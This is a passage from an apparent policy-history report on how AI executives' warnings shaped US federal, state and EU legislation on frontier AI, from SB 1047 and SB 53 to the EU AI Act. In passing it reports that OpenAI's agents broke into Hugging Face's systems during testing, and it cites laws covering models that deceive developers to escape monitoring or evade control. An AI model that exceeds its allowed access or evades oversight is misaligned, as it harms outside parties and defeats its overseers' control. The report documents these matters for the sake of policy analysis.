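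In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal followed their framework with a narrower bill that would require developers of advanced AI to undergo risk evaluations run by the Department of Energy. Congress did not pass it that year.

### Trump's order against state laws

Republican leaders tried again in the autumn to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, but failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. Like Biden in 2023, he used the presidency to pursue a policy that Congress would not enact.

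A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, so Trump's executive order relied on putting pressure on states. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list the laws the administration considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding, an idea the Senate had removed from the budget bill five months earlier. Trump also asked two of his advisers, including David Sacks, to draft a federal law that would override state rules.

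The order justified these measures by the need to win a race with foreign adversaries. But it said the proposed federal law should not override state child-safety laws, evidently because of Blackburn's objections. It made no similar exception for laws on catastrophic risk, which had fewer defenders in Congress.

### Was the window too small?

Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that advocates of AI safety pushed for too much during the policy window that ChatGPT opened. They sought rules for dangers that did not exist yet, such as AI that helps terrorists make pathogens. Advocates usually hedged these warnings, but policymakers remembered the vivid scenarios, and the advocates lost credibility when early evidence suggested that the biological risk was still limited. Such rules also impose burdens immediately, while their benefit is preventing a disaster that might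 not have happened anyway. The attempts provoked an organised opposition that would be ready for the next bill.

Leicht would have preferred advocates to concentrate on building expert institutions such as the AI Safety Institute, which make fewer enemies and whose advice is influential when a danger becomes concrete. Leicht concedes that waiting for better evidence makes less sense if AI is likely to become dangerous suddenly, with no smaller accidents first, and that anyone who believed this was the only chance to regulate should have pushed harder.

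Later events partly support this. Leicht warned in December 2024 that Biden's order was in peril, and Trump revoked it, along with its reporting rule, seven weeks later. The AI Safety Institute proved harder to abolish. The Trump administration kept it, but in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission more favourable to industry.

The argument that advocates demanded too much fits Congress less well than it fits California or Europe, where legislators voted on binding rules. No ambitious statute came near a vote in Congress, so advocates did not lose support there by pushing one. The more modest goal of securing the US AI Safety Institute was not met either. Carvão and colleagues found no bipartisan agreement on the institute's future, and Congress never gave it a secure basis in law. If legislators would not protect even a small body that runs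 voluntary tests of models, the size of the advocates' demands cannot have been the main obstacle. In Kingdon's terms, AI had reached the governmental agenda, the list of subjects getting officials' attention, but not the decision agenda, the shorter list of subjects up for an actual decision.

Leicht's point about credibility is stronger. Executives who say that AI will be dangerous in two or three years lose trust if nothing visible happens by then. But the absence of a disaster by 2024 did not refute forecasts that ran to 2025 or 2026. One adviser told Carvão and colleagues that a legislature needs two to five years to pass a bill. A legislature that takes that long has to start before the evidence is complete.

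### The five links from 2023 to 2025

Attention to AI rose sharply. Members introduced 75 AI bills in the Congress before ChatGPT's release and 150 in the next one. But at the May 2023 hearing, Hawley credited the product, saying the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Altman's warnings gave senators a reason to invite him and reporters something to quote, and they probably added to existing interest.

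The evidence that legislators took up the executives' claims is patchy. Blumenthal repeated the claim that dangerous AI might be close, and by June 2025 a few House members were themselves raising the risk of losing control of AI. Most legislators took the warnings to be about problems they already worked on, such as elections, jobs and copyright. In 2025 they took up the idea of a race with China far more readily. Altman's testimony was not the source of that idea, because Graham and Coons had talked about China in 2023 and Washington had been treating AI as a contest with Beijing for years.

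Elections did more than executives to move the issue between *venues*. A Judiciary subcommittee led on AI in 2023, and the Commerce Committee, under a Republican majority, led in 2025. Schumer's forums are the main exception, because executives' participation helped make a closed meeting with party leaders look like the natural place to decide AI policy.

Executives had the most influence on the content of texts that had no legal force. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework included the licensing requirement Altman had proposed, and the voluntary commitments were based on the companies' own safety practices. The binding part of Biden's order was limited to what the Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed.

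The chain broke at *adoption*. Congress did pass one significant AI law in this period, the Take It Down Act of May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires websites to remove them quickly. Teenage victims and their families had campaigned for it, and the House approved it by 409 votes to 2. Cruz sponsored it with Klobuchar in the same months that he was warning against European-style regulation and trying to stop the states from making AI laws.

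## Case history: state legislatures

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois all enacted binding rules for companies that train frontier models, while Congress enacted none. Executives had given state legislators much the same warnings they gave senators, so the warnings alone cannot explain the difference. Differences between state and federal institutions explain more of it. In all three states, Democrats held both chambers and the governor's office, an ordinary bill needed only a simple majority, and the legislative calendar pushed members to vote by a known date. A governor could still veto a bill, as happened with California's first attempt.

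### SB 1047 and the companies' letters

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of the June version, describes the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". California was trying to legislate on the basis of a projection, which congressional staff had told Carvão and colleagues was hard for Congress to do.

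Before training such a model, the bill would have required a developer to secure it against theft, build in a shutdown mechanism, and write a safety protocol naming the tests it would use. Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model. From 2028, an accredited auditor would also have had to certify compliance. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who rented enough power to train a covered model.

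The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of a model's development cost for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. The 10 per cent limit would have been at least $10 million for any model covered. A court could have ordered the company to delete a model that caused harm or posed an imminent threat of harm.

Meta objected in June that the bill misunderstood how developers build AI, and that it would discourage open models by making their developers responsible for what other people did with them. The committee's staff had tried to address part of this objection by pointing out that the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

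Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company thought the science of AI safety was too new for the state to prescribe practices in advance. It preferred that the state let developers write their own plans and hold them liable if harm followed. It asked Wiener to drop the Frontier Model Division and narrow the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred. A year earlier, Amodei had asked the US Senate for mandatory tests that AI models would have to pass.

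In August, Wiener granted much of Anthropic's request. He removed the division and allowed civil penalties only where harm had occurred or was imminent. He also replaced the requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one that they take "reasonable care", a more familiar and less demanding legal standard. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain.

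OpenAI opposed the bill the same day, 21 August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the AI revolution was only beginning, that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California, and that Washington should regulate frontier AI because it affected national security. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised any of the bill's provisions. SB 1047 was milder than the licensing agency Altman had asked the Senate for 15 months earlier, and the Assembly committee's staff had stressed that the bill created no licensing regime. OpenAI therefore objected mainly to a state regulating frontier AI instead of Washington.

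Elon Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August, calling the decision "a tough call". The bill would have bound his company xAI, so supporting it was riskier for him than praising a rival's essay. It would also have bound OpenAI, which he was suing.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, saying the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks.

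### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main complaint was that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. It would impose strict duties on a large model even when it did something trivial, and might give the public a false sense of security by exempting small specialised models that could be just as dangerous. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) summarises the same objection, that the bill did not adequately consider whether companies had deployed a system in a high-risk environment.

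The veto message gives little support to the futility account, because Newsom did not argue that powerful AI was inevitable or that China would build it first. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that California might need its own rules if Congress did nothing. But he wanted those rules to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so the economic argument evidently mattered to him.

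Political pressure is another explanation for the veto. Linklaters, a law firm, notes that it followed strong opposition from Silicon Valley and from prominent members of Newsom's own party, including the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi. Newsom signed 18 other AI bills that year, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. Many of them dealt with existing problems such as deepfakes, while SB 1047 depended more on a forecast than any of them did.

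### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise him on frontier models. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the former California Supreme Court judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outsiders assess models. It also said that companies' own tests showed models becoming more capable in areas relevant to biological weapons. The report thus supported forecasts with some of the evidence Newsom had asked for, part of which came from the AI companies.

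In July, Wiener used the report to add transparency rules to SB 53, a bill he had introduced that January. The Senate had already passed the bill 37 to 0, but that vote is weak evidence of support for regulating frontier AI, because the bill then covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The subject line of *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (Bennett, 2025) still reflects the narrower bill.

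Legislators then weakened the requirements in SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped compulsory audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also let companies keep their assessments of internal models confidential, as long as the state received summaries.

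| Subject | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training costs, and some modified versions | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Before training | Safety protocol, protection from theft and a shutdown mechanism | No separate duty |
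| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Company sets its own standards, publishes them and must follow them |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed once the company publishes a report on the model |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None; the company must describe its use of outside assessors |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
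| Large computing clusters | Owners check customers' identity | No duty |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection for employees who work on safety risks |

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, although it had the same fault he had found in SB 1047. It still identifies frontier models by the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, adds a criterion for the developer's revenue, and applies regardless of whether a hospital or a power grid uses the model. His stated objection therefore cannot fully explain why he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 differed mainly in requiring much less of companies, and Newsom's own experts had endorsed the general approach.

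SB 53 nonetheless covers dangers that senators in Washington had hardly discussed in 2023. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" includes the risk that a model evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if it does so outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The law requires companies to follow the safety plans they publish.

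OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on SB 53. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to avoid state duties that duplicated federal or foreign ones, noting that it intended to sign the European Union's code of practice and had agreed to federal testing. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last cuts were made by amendment. It preferred a federal law but said advances in powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Anthropic was using a claim of imminence to argue that a state should act first if the technology would arrive before Congress could act.

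This history supports the capture account. The final text moved towards what industry wanted, for reasons the committee's staff recorded, and it resembles Anthropic's request of October 2024. But the bill's sponsors were advocacy groups, including the youth organisation Encode Justice, and independent experts had also recommended transparency. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the technology trade group Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill after the cuts. Whether the result counts as capture in Wei and colleagues' sense depends on whether audits and higher penalties would have served the public better, and California has no experience with either that could settle the question.

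### New York softens its bill, Illinois restores audits

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The original text prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

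Technology trade groups opposed New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it in 2026. The agreed changes removed the ban on unsafe releases, cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced most of the text with language close to California's. Hochul presented the result as a common benchmark for the leading technology states. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's.

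Illinois's SB 315 copied California's definitions and thresholds but restored the audits that California had dropped. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028. Three law firms, including Skadden, treat this as the first such requirement in the country. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it a significant step beyond the earlier laws. A local news report says New York requires a single audit, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which compares the three laws in detail, says New York requires none.

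The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. The trade group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without a national standard. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, answered that accounting firms and specialist companies could already do the audits, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Amendments before passage delayed some duties until 2028, clarified auditors' qualifications, protected company secrets and specified that private citizens could not sue. Anthropic had requested some of these changes, but others came from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, an advocacy group that wanted the audits.

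OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 with its audit requirement. A year earlier, California legislators had removed the same requirement from a bill. The arrival of Mythos Preview in April 2026 probably explains some of the change, but the audits are also fairly mild because they check whether a company has followed its own safety plan. Scott Wisor of Secure AI made the obvious objection that a company can do everything in its plan and still release something dangerous (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

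Illinois's clause on federal standards may outlast the other provisions. All three states let companies comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois requires that standard to include audits at least as rigorous as its own. Congress could override the clause, but until it does, a company that wants a federal rule to replace the state rules has a reason to ask for federal audits.

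### OpenAI's endorsements in 2026

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 because it thought the federal government should act. By April 2026 it was telling an Illinois Senate committee that states could lead if they adopted matching laws. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) recommended that the states' common rules under reverse federalism include published safety plans, incident reports and independent audits. Such rules could serve as a national baseline before Congress acts, because companies generally sell the same model everywhere. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market.

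Lehane also warned states against "policy creep" and said they should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. OpenAI was encouraging states to copy laws it could accept, which is consistent with both sincere concern and venue shopping.

In August, OpenAI went further and asked California to strengthen SB 53, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Among other things, the company proposed requiring developers to promptly notify any organisation whose systems their models broke into during development or testing. OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, was unimpressed by the industry's change of mind, noting that less than a year earlier some of the companies asking for regulation had been trying to overturn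 most state AI laws.

The state bills that OpenAI endorsed on 9 September, citing the jump in capabilities, were four from California. It did not say which of them it had changed its mind about. All four became law within three weeks:

- **SB 813**, signed on 9 September, sets criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks.
- **AB 1405**, signed the same day, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from work that companies need to comply with state law.
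- **SB 1119**, signed on 10 September, limits the time children can spend with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a child may harm themselves.
- **AB 1864**, signed on 30 September, makes gene-synthesis companies verify their customers and check the genetic material they order.

OpenAI's statement could not have helped any of these bills through the legislature, because Lehane described all four as already on their way to the governor. Newsom signed two of them the day the statement was published, so it had almost no time to influence him. Earlier private lobbying may have mattered more. OpenAI had sent Newsom a letter supporting SB 1119 on 28 August.

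The endorsements also committed OpenAI to less than the headline suggests. AB 1864 regulates gene-synthesis companies. SB 813 and AB 1405 are mainly rules for auditors, and the Business Software Alliance opposed both because it feared California would develop standards that differed from national ones. SB 1119 is the exception because it could expose OpenAI to lawsuits. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him advice.

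### The reasons legislators gave

The official reasons given for these bills rarely include executives' forecasts. For example, the Assembly staff's analysis of SB 1047 opens with a long quotation from a June 2024 open letter by current and former employees of AI companies, rather than executives. The employees warned that AI could lead to human extinction and that their companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

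The analysis also refers to what the companies themselves had said and done. The letter says that AI companies "have acknowledged these risks", and the committee's staff argued that the bill's risk assessments resembled procedures the developers already claimed to follow. The staff called such assessments the "bare minimum" Californians should expect from an industry that claimed to have their interests at heart. By warning about AI and publishing voluntary safety policies, the companies had made it harder to argue that a similar legal duty was unreasonable. This may be one of the most important effects of executives' warnings, and it doesn't require legislators to believe that powerful AI will arrive by any particular date.

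California's committee hearings also gave executives less opportunity to speak than the US Senate's did. At the June 2024 hearing on SB 1047, the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two witnesses with two minutes each, according to a transcript from CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Other supporters and opponents could give only their name, organisation and position.

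By the time SB 53 reached its final committee, the governor's experts had replaced the employees as the main authority. Staff referred to catastrophic harms that "many experts have warned of" and presented the bill as a way to carry out the working group's report.

In Illinois, legislators based their case more on events. Didech said the harms were not theoretical, and cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, said the state should not repeat its early neglect of social media. She and Governor JB Pritzker also blamed Congress for failing to act.

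Didech also mentioned Mythos, which Anthropic had called too dangerous to release publicly. This is the clearest case of a state legislator using a company's warning to justify a frontier AI law. But the warning was about an existing model, and Anthropic had backed it by restricting a product it could have sold, so a legislator could find it persuasive without trusting Amodei's forecast.

The other 2026 laws respond to more familiar concerns. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that supporters of SB 1119 talked about teenagers' mental health. On 30 September Newsom signed bills that stop employers from relying only on AI to dismiss or discipline workers and require them to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff. A union leader quoted in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just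 got stronger* (2026) said workers had demanded such rules. Executives had been predicting enormous job losses for more than a year, which may have added to the demand, but unions have campaigned against automation for much longer.

These public reasons probably understate the executives' influence. A legislator who quotes the industry risks being accused of serving it, and so may prefer to cite a professor or a victim.

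### How state AI bills become partisan

State legislators were willing to regulate AI before the current wave of claims that powerful AI is near. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, nearly a year before ChatGPT was released, and received answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states. Sixty-five per cent of respondents said it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73 per cent considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

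The parties disagreed about methods. Sixty-seven per cent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Republicans also gave more weight to the views of private companies. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators replied, none of them from California, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. Still, the survey is a reason to avoid crediting executives with support for regulation that already existed.

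Jacobson and colleagues also studied four debates over laws that passed:

- In Idaho in 2019, the Republican sponsor of a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial first argued that such software could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, he switched to the public's right to see how the software worked, and the amended bill passed unanimously. The bail industry, whose business the software threatened, had helped to draft it.
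- In Illinois in 2019, both parties backed a rule that employers must tell applicants when AI analyses their video interviews. Two years later some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race.
- In Colorado in 2021, insurers fought civil rights and consumer groups over discrimination by insurance algorithms. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote.
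- In Colorado in 2022, six academics supported limits on facial recognition in schools and police departments. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for this one.

The researchers use these cases to distinguish venue shopping from what they call *subsystem shopping*. A policy subsystem is the established set of people, arguments and institutions around a subject such as policing or insurance. Advocates who cannot change which legislature decides their bill can still present it as being about a different subject. In Colorado, presenting facial recognition as an issue for schools as well as the police kept the debate from becoming the usual partisan dispute over crime. In Idaho, the sponsor changed his bill's framing from racial justice to government transparency.

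Frontier AI bills fit the pattern that Jacobson and colleagues associate with bipartisan votes. The danger is new, neither party has long been identified with it, and the bills rely mainly on disclosure. Claims that powerful AI is near could therefore help advocates by giving them a problem without a partisan history. The near-unanimous votes in Illinois are consistent with this. But the researchers warn that agreement on mild rules can be a "pseudo-consensus", in which one side expects stricter rules later and the other hopes to prevent them. They studied only successful bills from before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether warnings from executives would have changed the votes.

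Statistical studies suggest that whether state AI bills pass depends mostly on ordinary politics. Kim's *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* analysed more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025. Bills were more likely to pass if their sponsor's party controlled the legislature and the governorship, if they had more co-sponsors, and if the state had more technology jobs. Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, and colleagues examined 181 bills from 2018 to 2022. They found that states adopted fewer AI policies when inflation and unemployment rose, and more when Democrats controlled the whole government.

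In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi was asked about the gap between public talk of extinction and what legislators were doing. He answered that legislators were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem". His study found no sign that states were copying each other, but he expected copying to start, and it has since done so with the three frontier laws. Legislators in New York and Illinois already had California's text and so had less to decide, which means the three laws are not independent tests.

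### The five links in the states

Executives helped draw attention to SB 1047 partly by objecting to it. Fortune (2024) attributed the national interest in the bill to "vocal pushback from Silicon Valley", at a time when California was considering dozens of other AI bills. The bill might have been much less famous if the industry had stayed quiet, but legislators would still have been interested in regulating AI, given how many already wanted to in 2021.

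State legislators rarely repeated an executive's timeline. They built their own arguments from company material, including the voluntary safety policies, the test results in the expert report and the decision to restrict Mythos. The informed-warning account fits Illinois better than California, because Didech cited a company's warning when he explained a binding law, though he also cited actual attacks.

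Claims that powerful AI was near influenced the debate over whether states or Congress should regulate it, but did not settle it. Anthropic said powerful AI would arrive too soon to wait for Congress, while OpenAI at first said the technology was too important to leave to a state. OpenAI later accepted state laws as a route to a federal law. Wiener had introduced his bill before either company wrote to him, and every state had an obvious reason to proceed because Congress had not acted.

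The companies' influence was greatest on the bills' content, and until 2026 they generally used it to make the rules milder. Legislators removed an agency and most early enforcement from SB 1047 at Anthropic's request, and they removed audits from SB 53 because of industry opposition. The executives' forecasts would have justified stronger rules than their companies asked for. Advocacy groups and outside experts did more than the companies to keep catastrophic risk in the bills.

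Whether the bills became law depended on governors. Newsom vetoed the strong bill, which OpenAI and Meta opposed and Anthropic supported only hesitantly. Hochul insisted on a weaker bill. Newsom and Pritzker then signed bills that at least one leading AI company had endorsed. With so few cases, we can't tell whether the companies' support mattered or the lighter duties that won it. Pritzker's signature is the best evidence that a governor will go beyond California's rules, but both OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted the bill's audits by then.

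## Case history: the European Union and Britain

The European Union had been working on an AI law for more than a year and a half when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time executives' claims that powerful AI was near reached Brussels, much of the text already existed. British ministers ruled out a new AI law four months after the release, shortly before the claims reached London.

### General-purpose models enter the AI Act

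The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft banned a few uses of AI, put strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, and left most others alone. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each prepared amendments and then negotiated a common text. Because the draft regulated particular uses, it was poorly suited to models that could be used for many different tasks.

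Three OpenAI employees met European officials in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, according to Commission documents cited in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). The employees worried that general-purpose AI systems would count as high-risk by default. A Commission source recalled that the company feared "overregulation" but "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

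OpenAI responded that September with a seven-page white paper. It wrote that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. It asked officials to scrap an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted narrower rules for education and employment, so that drafting an exam question for a teacher to check would not count as high-risk. Finally, it wanted to be able to update a model for safety reasons without waiting for an official assessment.

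None of these requests relied on a claim that powerful AI was near. OpenAI argued for lighter duties on the grounds that its models were tools whose risks came mainly from how customers used them. In March 2023 its staff showed Commission officials ChatGPT's safety features and explained that the company could adjust the model to refuse questions about dangerous substances. Two months later Altman told American senators that the most capable models needed licences. Eight days after that, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

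Altman's positions do not strictly contradict each other, because he wanted licences for future models, while the Act would have bound models OpenAI was already selling. Still, the company stressed the dangers of AI to legislators who had no bill and reassured legislators who were already considering one.

The version that Parliament adopted in June 2023 left out the amendment OpenAI disliked. It created a separate category for "foundation models", powerful models trained on large amounts of data. Their developers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose copyrighted training material, which was less than the high-risk rules required. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. OpenAI told *Time* that it had supported the new category.

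This is decent evidence for the capture account, since OpenAI made its request before the text moved towards it. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing, so OpenAI's own contribution is uncertain. Parliament was also adding duties that the Commission's 2021 draft lacked, so OpenAI faced heavier rules than it would have under that draft, though lighter ones than some legislators wanted.

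### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the revolt of November 2023

By the autumn, Parliament and Spain, which was chairing the Council, favoured two tiers of duties. Developers of "high-impact" models would have to try to break their own safeguards before release and accept outside audits afterwards.

On 9 November 2023, at a meeting of a Council technical committee, Germany, France and Italy opposed any regulation of foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because they had nothing left to discuss, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Ten days later, Euractiv (2023) described an informal paper in which the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Companies would follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first for breaking them.

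The governments were responding to two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which feared that strict rules would leave them unable to compete with American and Chinese companies. Mistral was only seven months old, but its advisers included Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until the previous year. Its argument belongs to the futility account, with Europe as the country that is already behind. To find it persuasive, a minister only had to believe that AI would be a big industry and that France should have some of it, not that superhuman AI was near.

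The revolt changed less than its sponsors hoped. The deal that negotiators reached in December kept the two tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and adopt a policy on copyright. Developers of models above the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations must also evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The three governments did get codes of practice as the main way to comply, but these were backed by fines. The deal also exempted open models below the threshold from some of the documentation requirements, which suited Mistral.

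Lobbying then moved to the code of practice, a document separate from the Act that would spell out companies' duties in detail. In March 2025, some of the legislators who had negotiated the Act complained that the third draft heavily watered down the tests for systemic risks and conflicted with the law (Fortune, 2025).

All this activity did little to change how Parliament as a whole talked about AI. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the narratives in its documents from 2020 to 2024, meaning their accounts of who acts, who benefits and what should be done. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from the German internet research institute where Goldmann works, reports that the narratives stayed remarkably stable, even after ChatGPT's release. Throughout the period, the documents portrayed AI as something governments could control through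 coordinated rules, and they featured more heroes and beneficiaries than villains.

Goldmann and Plümer found that Parliament added a whole category of regulation while its image of AI stayed the same, whereas Baumgartner and Jones would have expected a new policy image to accompany such a major change in the rules. The most likely explanation is that the old image already favoured regulation, so legislators could extend it to a new product. The finding also counts against the futility account, since Parliament remained confident that it could govern AI after two years of talk about races and inevitability. However, official documents are cautiously worded and may not show changes in what individual members thought.

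### Von der Leyen's forecast

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, took up the executives' claims more readily than Parliament did. In September 2023 she told Parliament that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, repeating a one-sentence statement that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed in May. The broadcaster VOV World reported that she proposed a worldwide expert panel on AI like the one on climate change. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, notes that seconds later she praised the voluntary rules American companies had accepted.

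The best-documented case of a politician adopting an executive's timeline is von der Leyen (2025), *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, given on 20 May 2025. She argued that the EU's current seven-year spending plan, which governments negotiated in 2019 and 2020, was too rigid because it had allocated 90 per cent of the money from the start and left less than 4 per cent for flexible use. As an example of what planners could not foresee, she said that during those negotiations "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." Her next example was storms, floods and heatwaves.

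She used the forecast to argue for a more flexible budget and did not ask for any new rules for AI companies. Later in the speech she promoted a fund to invest in European industries, including AI. Her argument would have been nearly as strong without the sentences on AI, because the pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine and the floods in Italy had all forced the EU to find money it had not planned for.

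The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind the forecast. Combs reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that, after a long freedom-of-information process, the Commission disclosed that its sources were statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. Officials rarely leave such a clear record of which executives they relied on.

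On 10 November 2025 the group published an open letter to von der Leyen from 73 scientists (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), reproduces its main passages. The signers called the executives' remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and objected that she had repeated them "without independent scientific verification". They asked her to retract the forecast and seek impartial evidence. Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council and one of the signers, warned that hype could lead the Commission to propose harmful policies and waste public money.

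The Commission did not retract the comment, but RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes a spokesperson who denied that it was predicting human-level AI the following year. The spokesperson said the Commission meant only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", and that plans should not depend on forecasts five or ten years old. This was a partial retreat from von der Leyen's statement, because "approach human reasoning" is a lower standard than human-level AI. The weaker claim would have been enough to support her argument about the budget.

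A year later, the forecast looks better than the letter. By late 2026, AI models had made advances on major open problems in mathematics and could work for days with little supervision. On any ordinary reading, AI did approach human reasoning in 2026, and it surpassed most specialists in some kinds of mathematics and programming. The signers were wrong to treat the executives' financial interest as a reason to think the forecast was baseless.

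They had a stronger case about procedure. The Commission employs its own scientists at its Joint Research Centre, yet it based a claim about the future of AI on the views of two people who sell AI models and one who sells the chips. An official with no other source cannot tell a good forecast from a bad one. Amodei's forecast about AI writing code, made two months before the speech, was too early, and a budget based on it would have been wrong.

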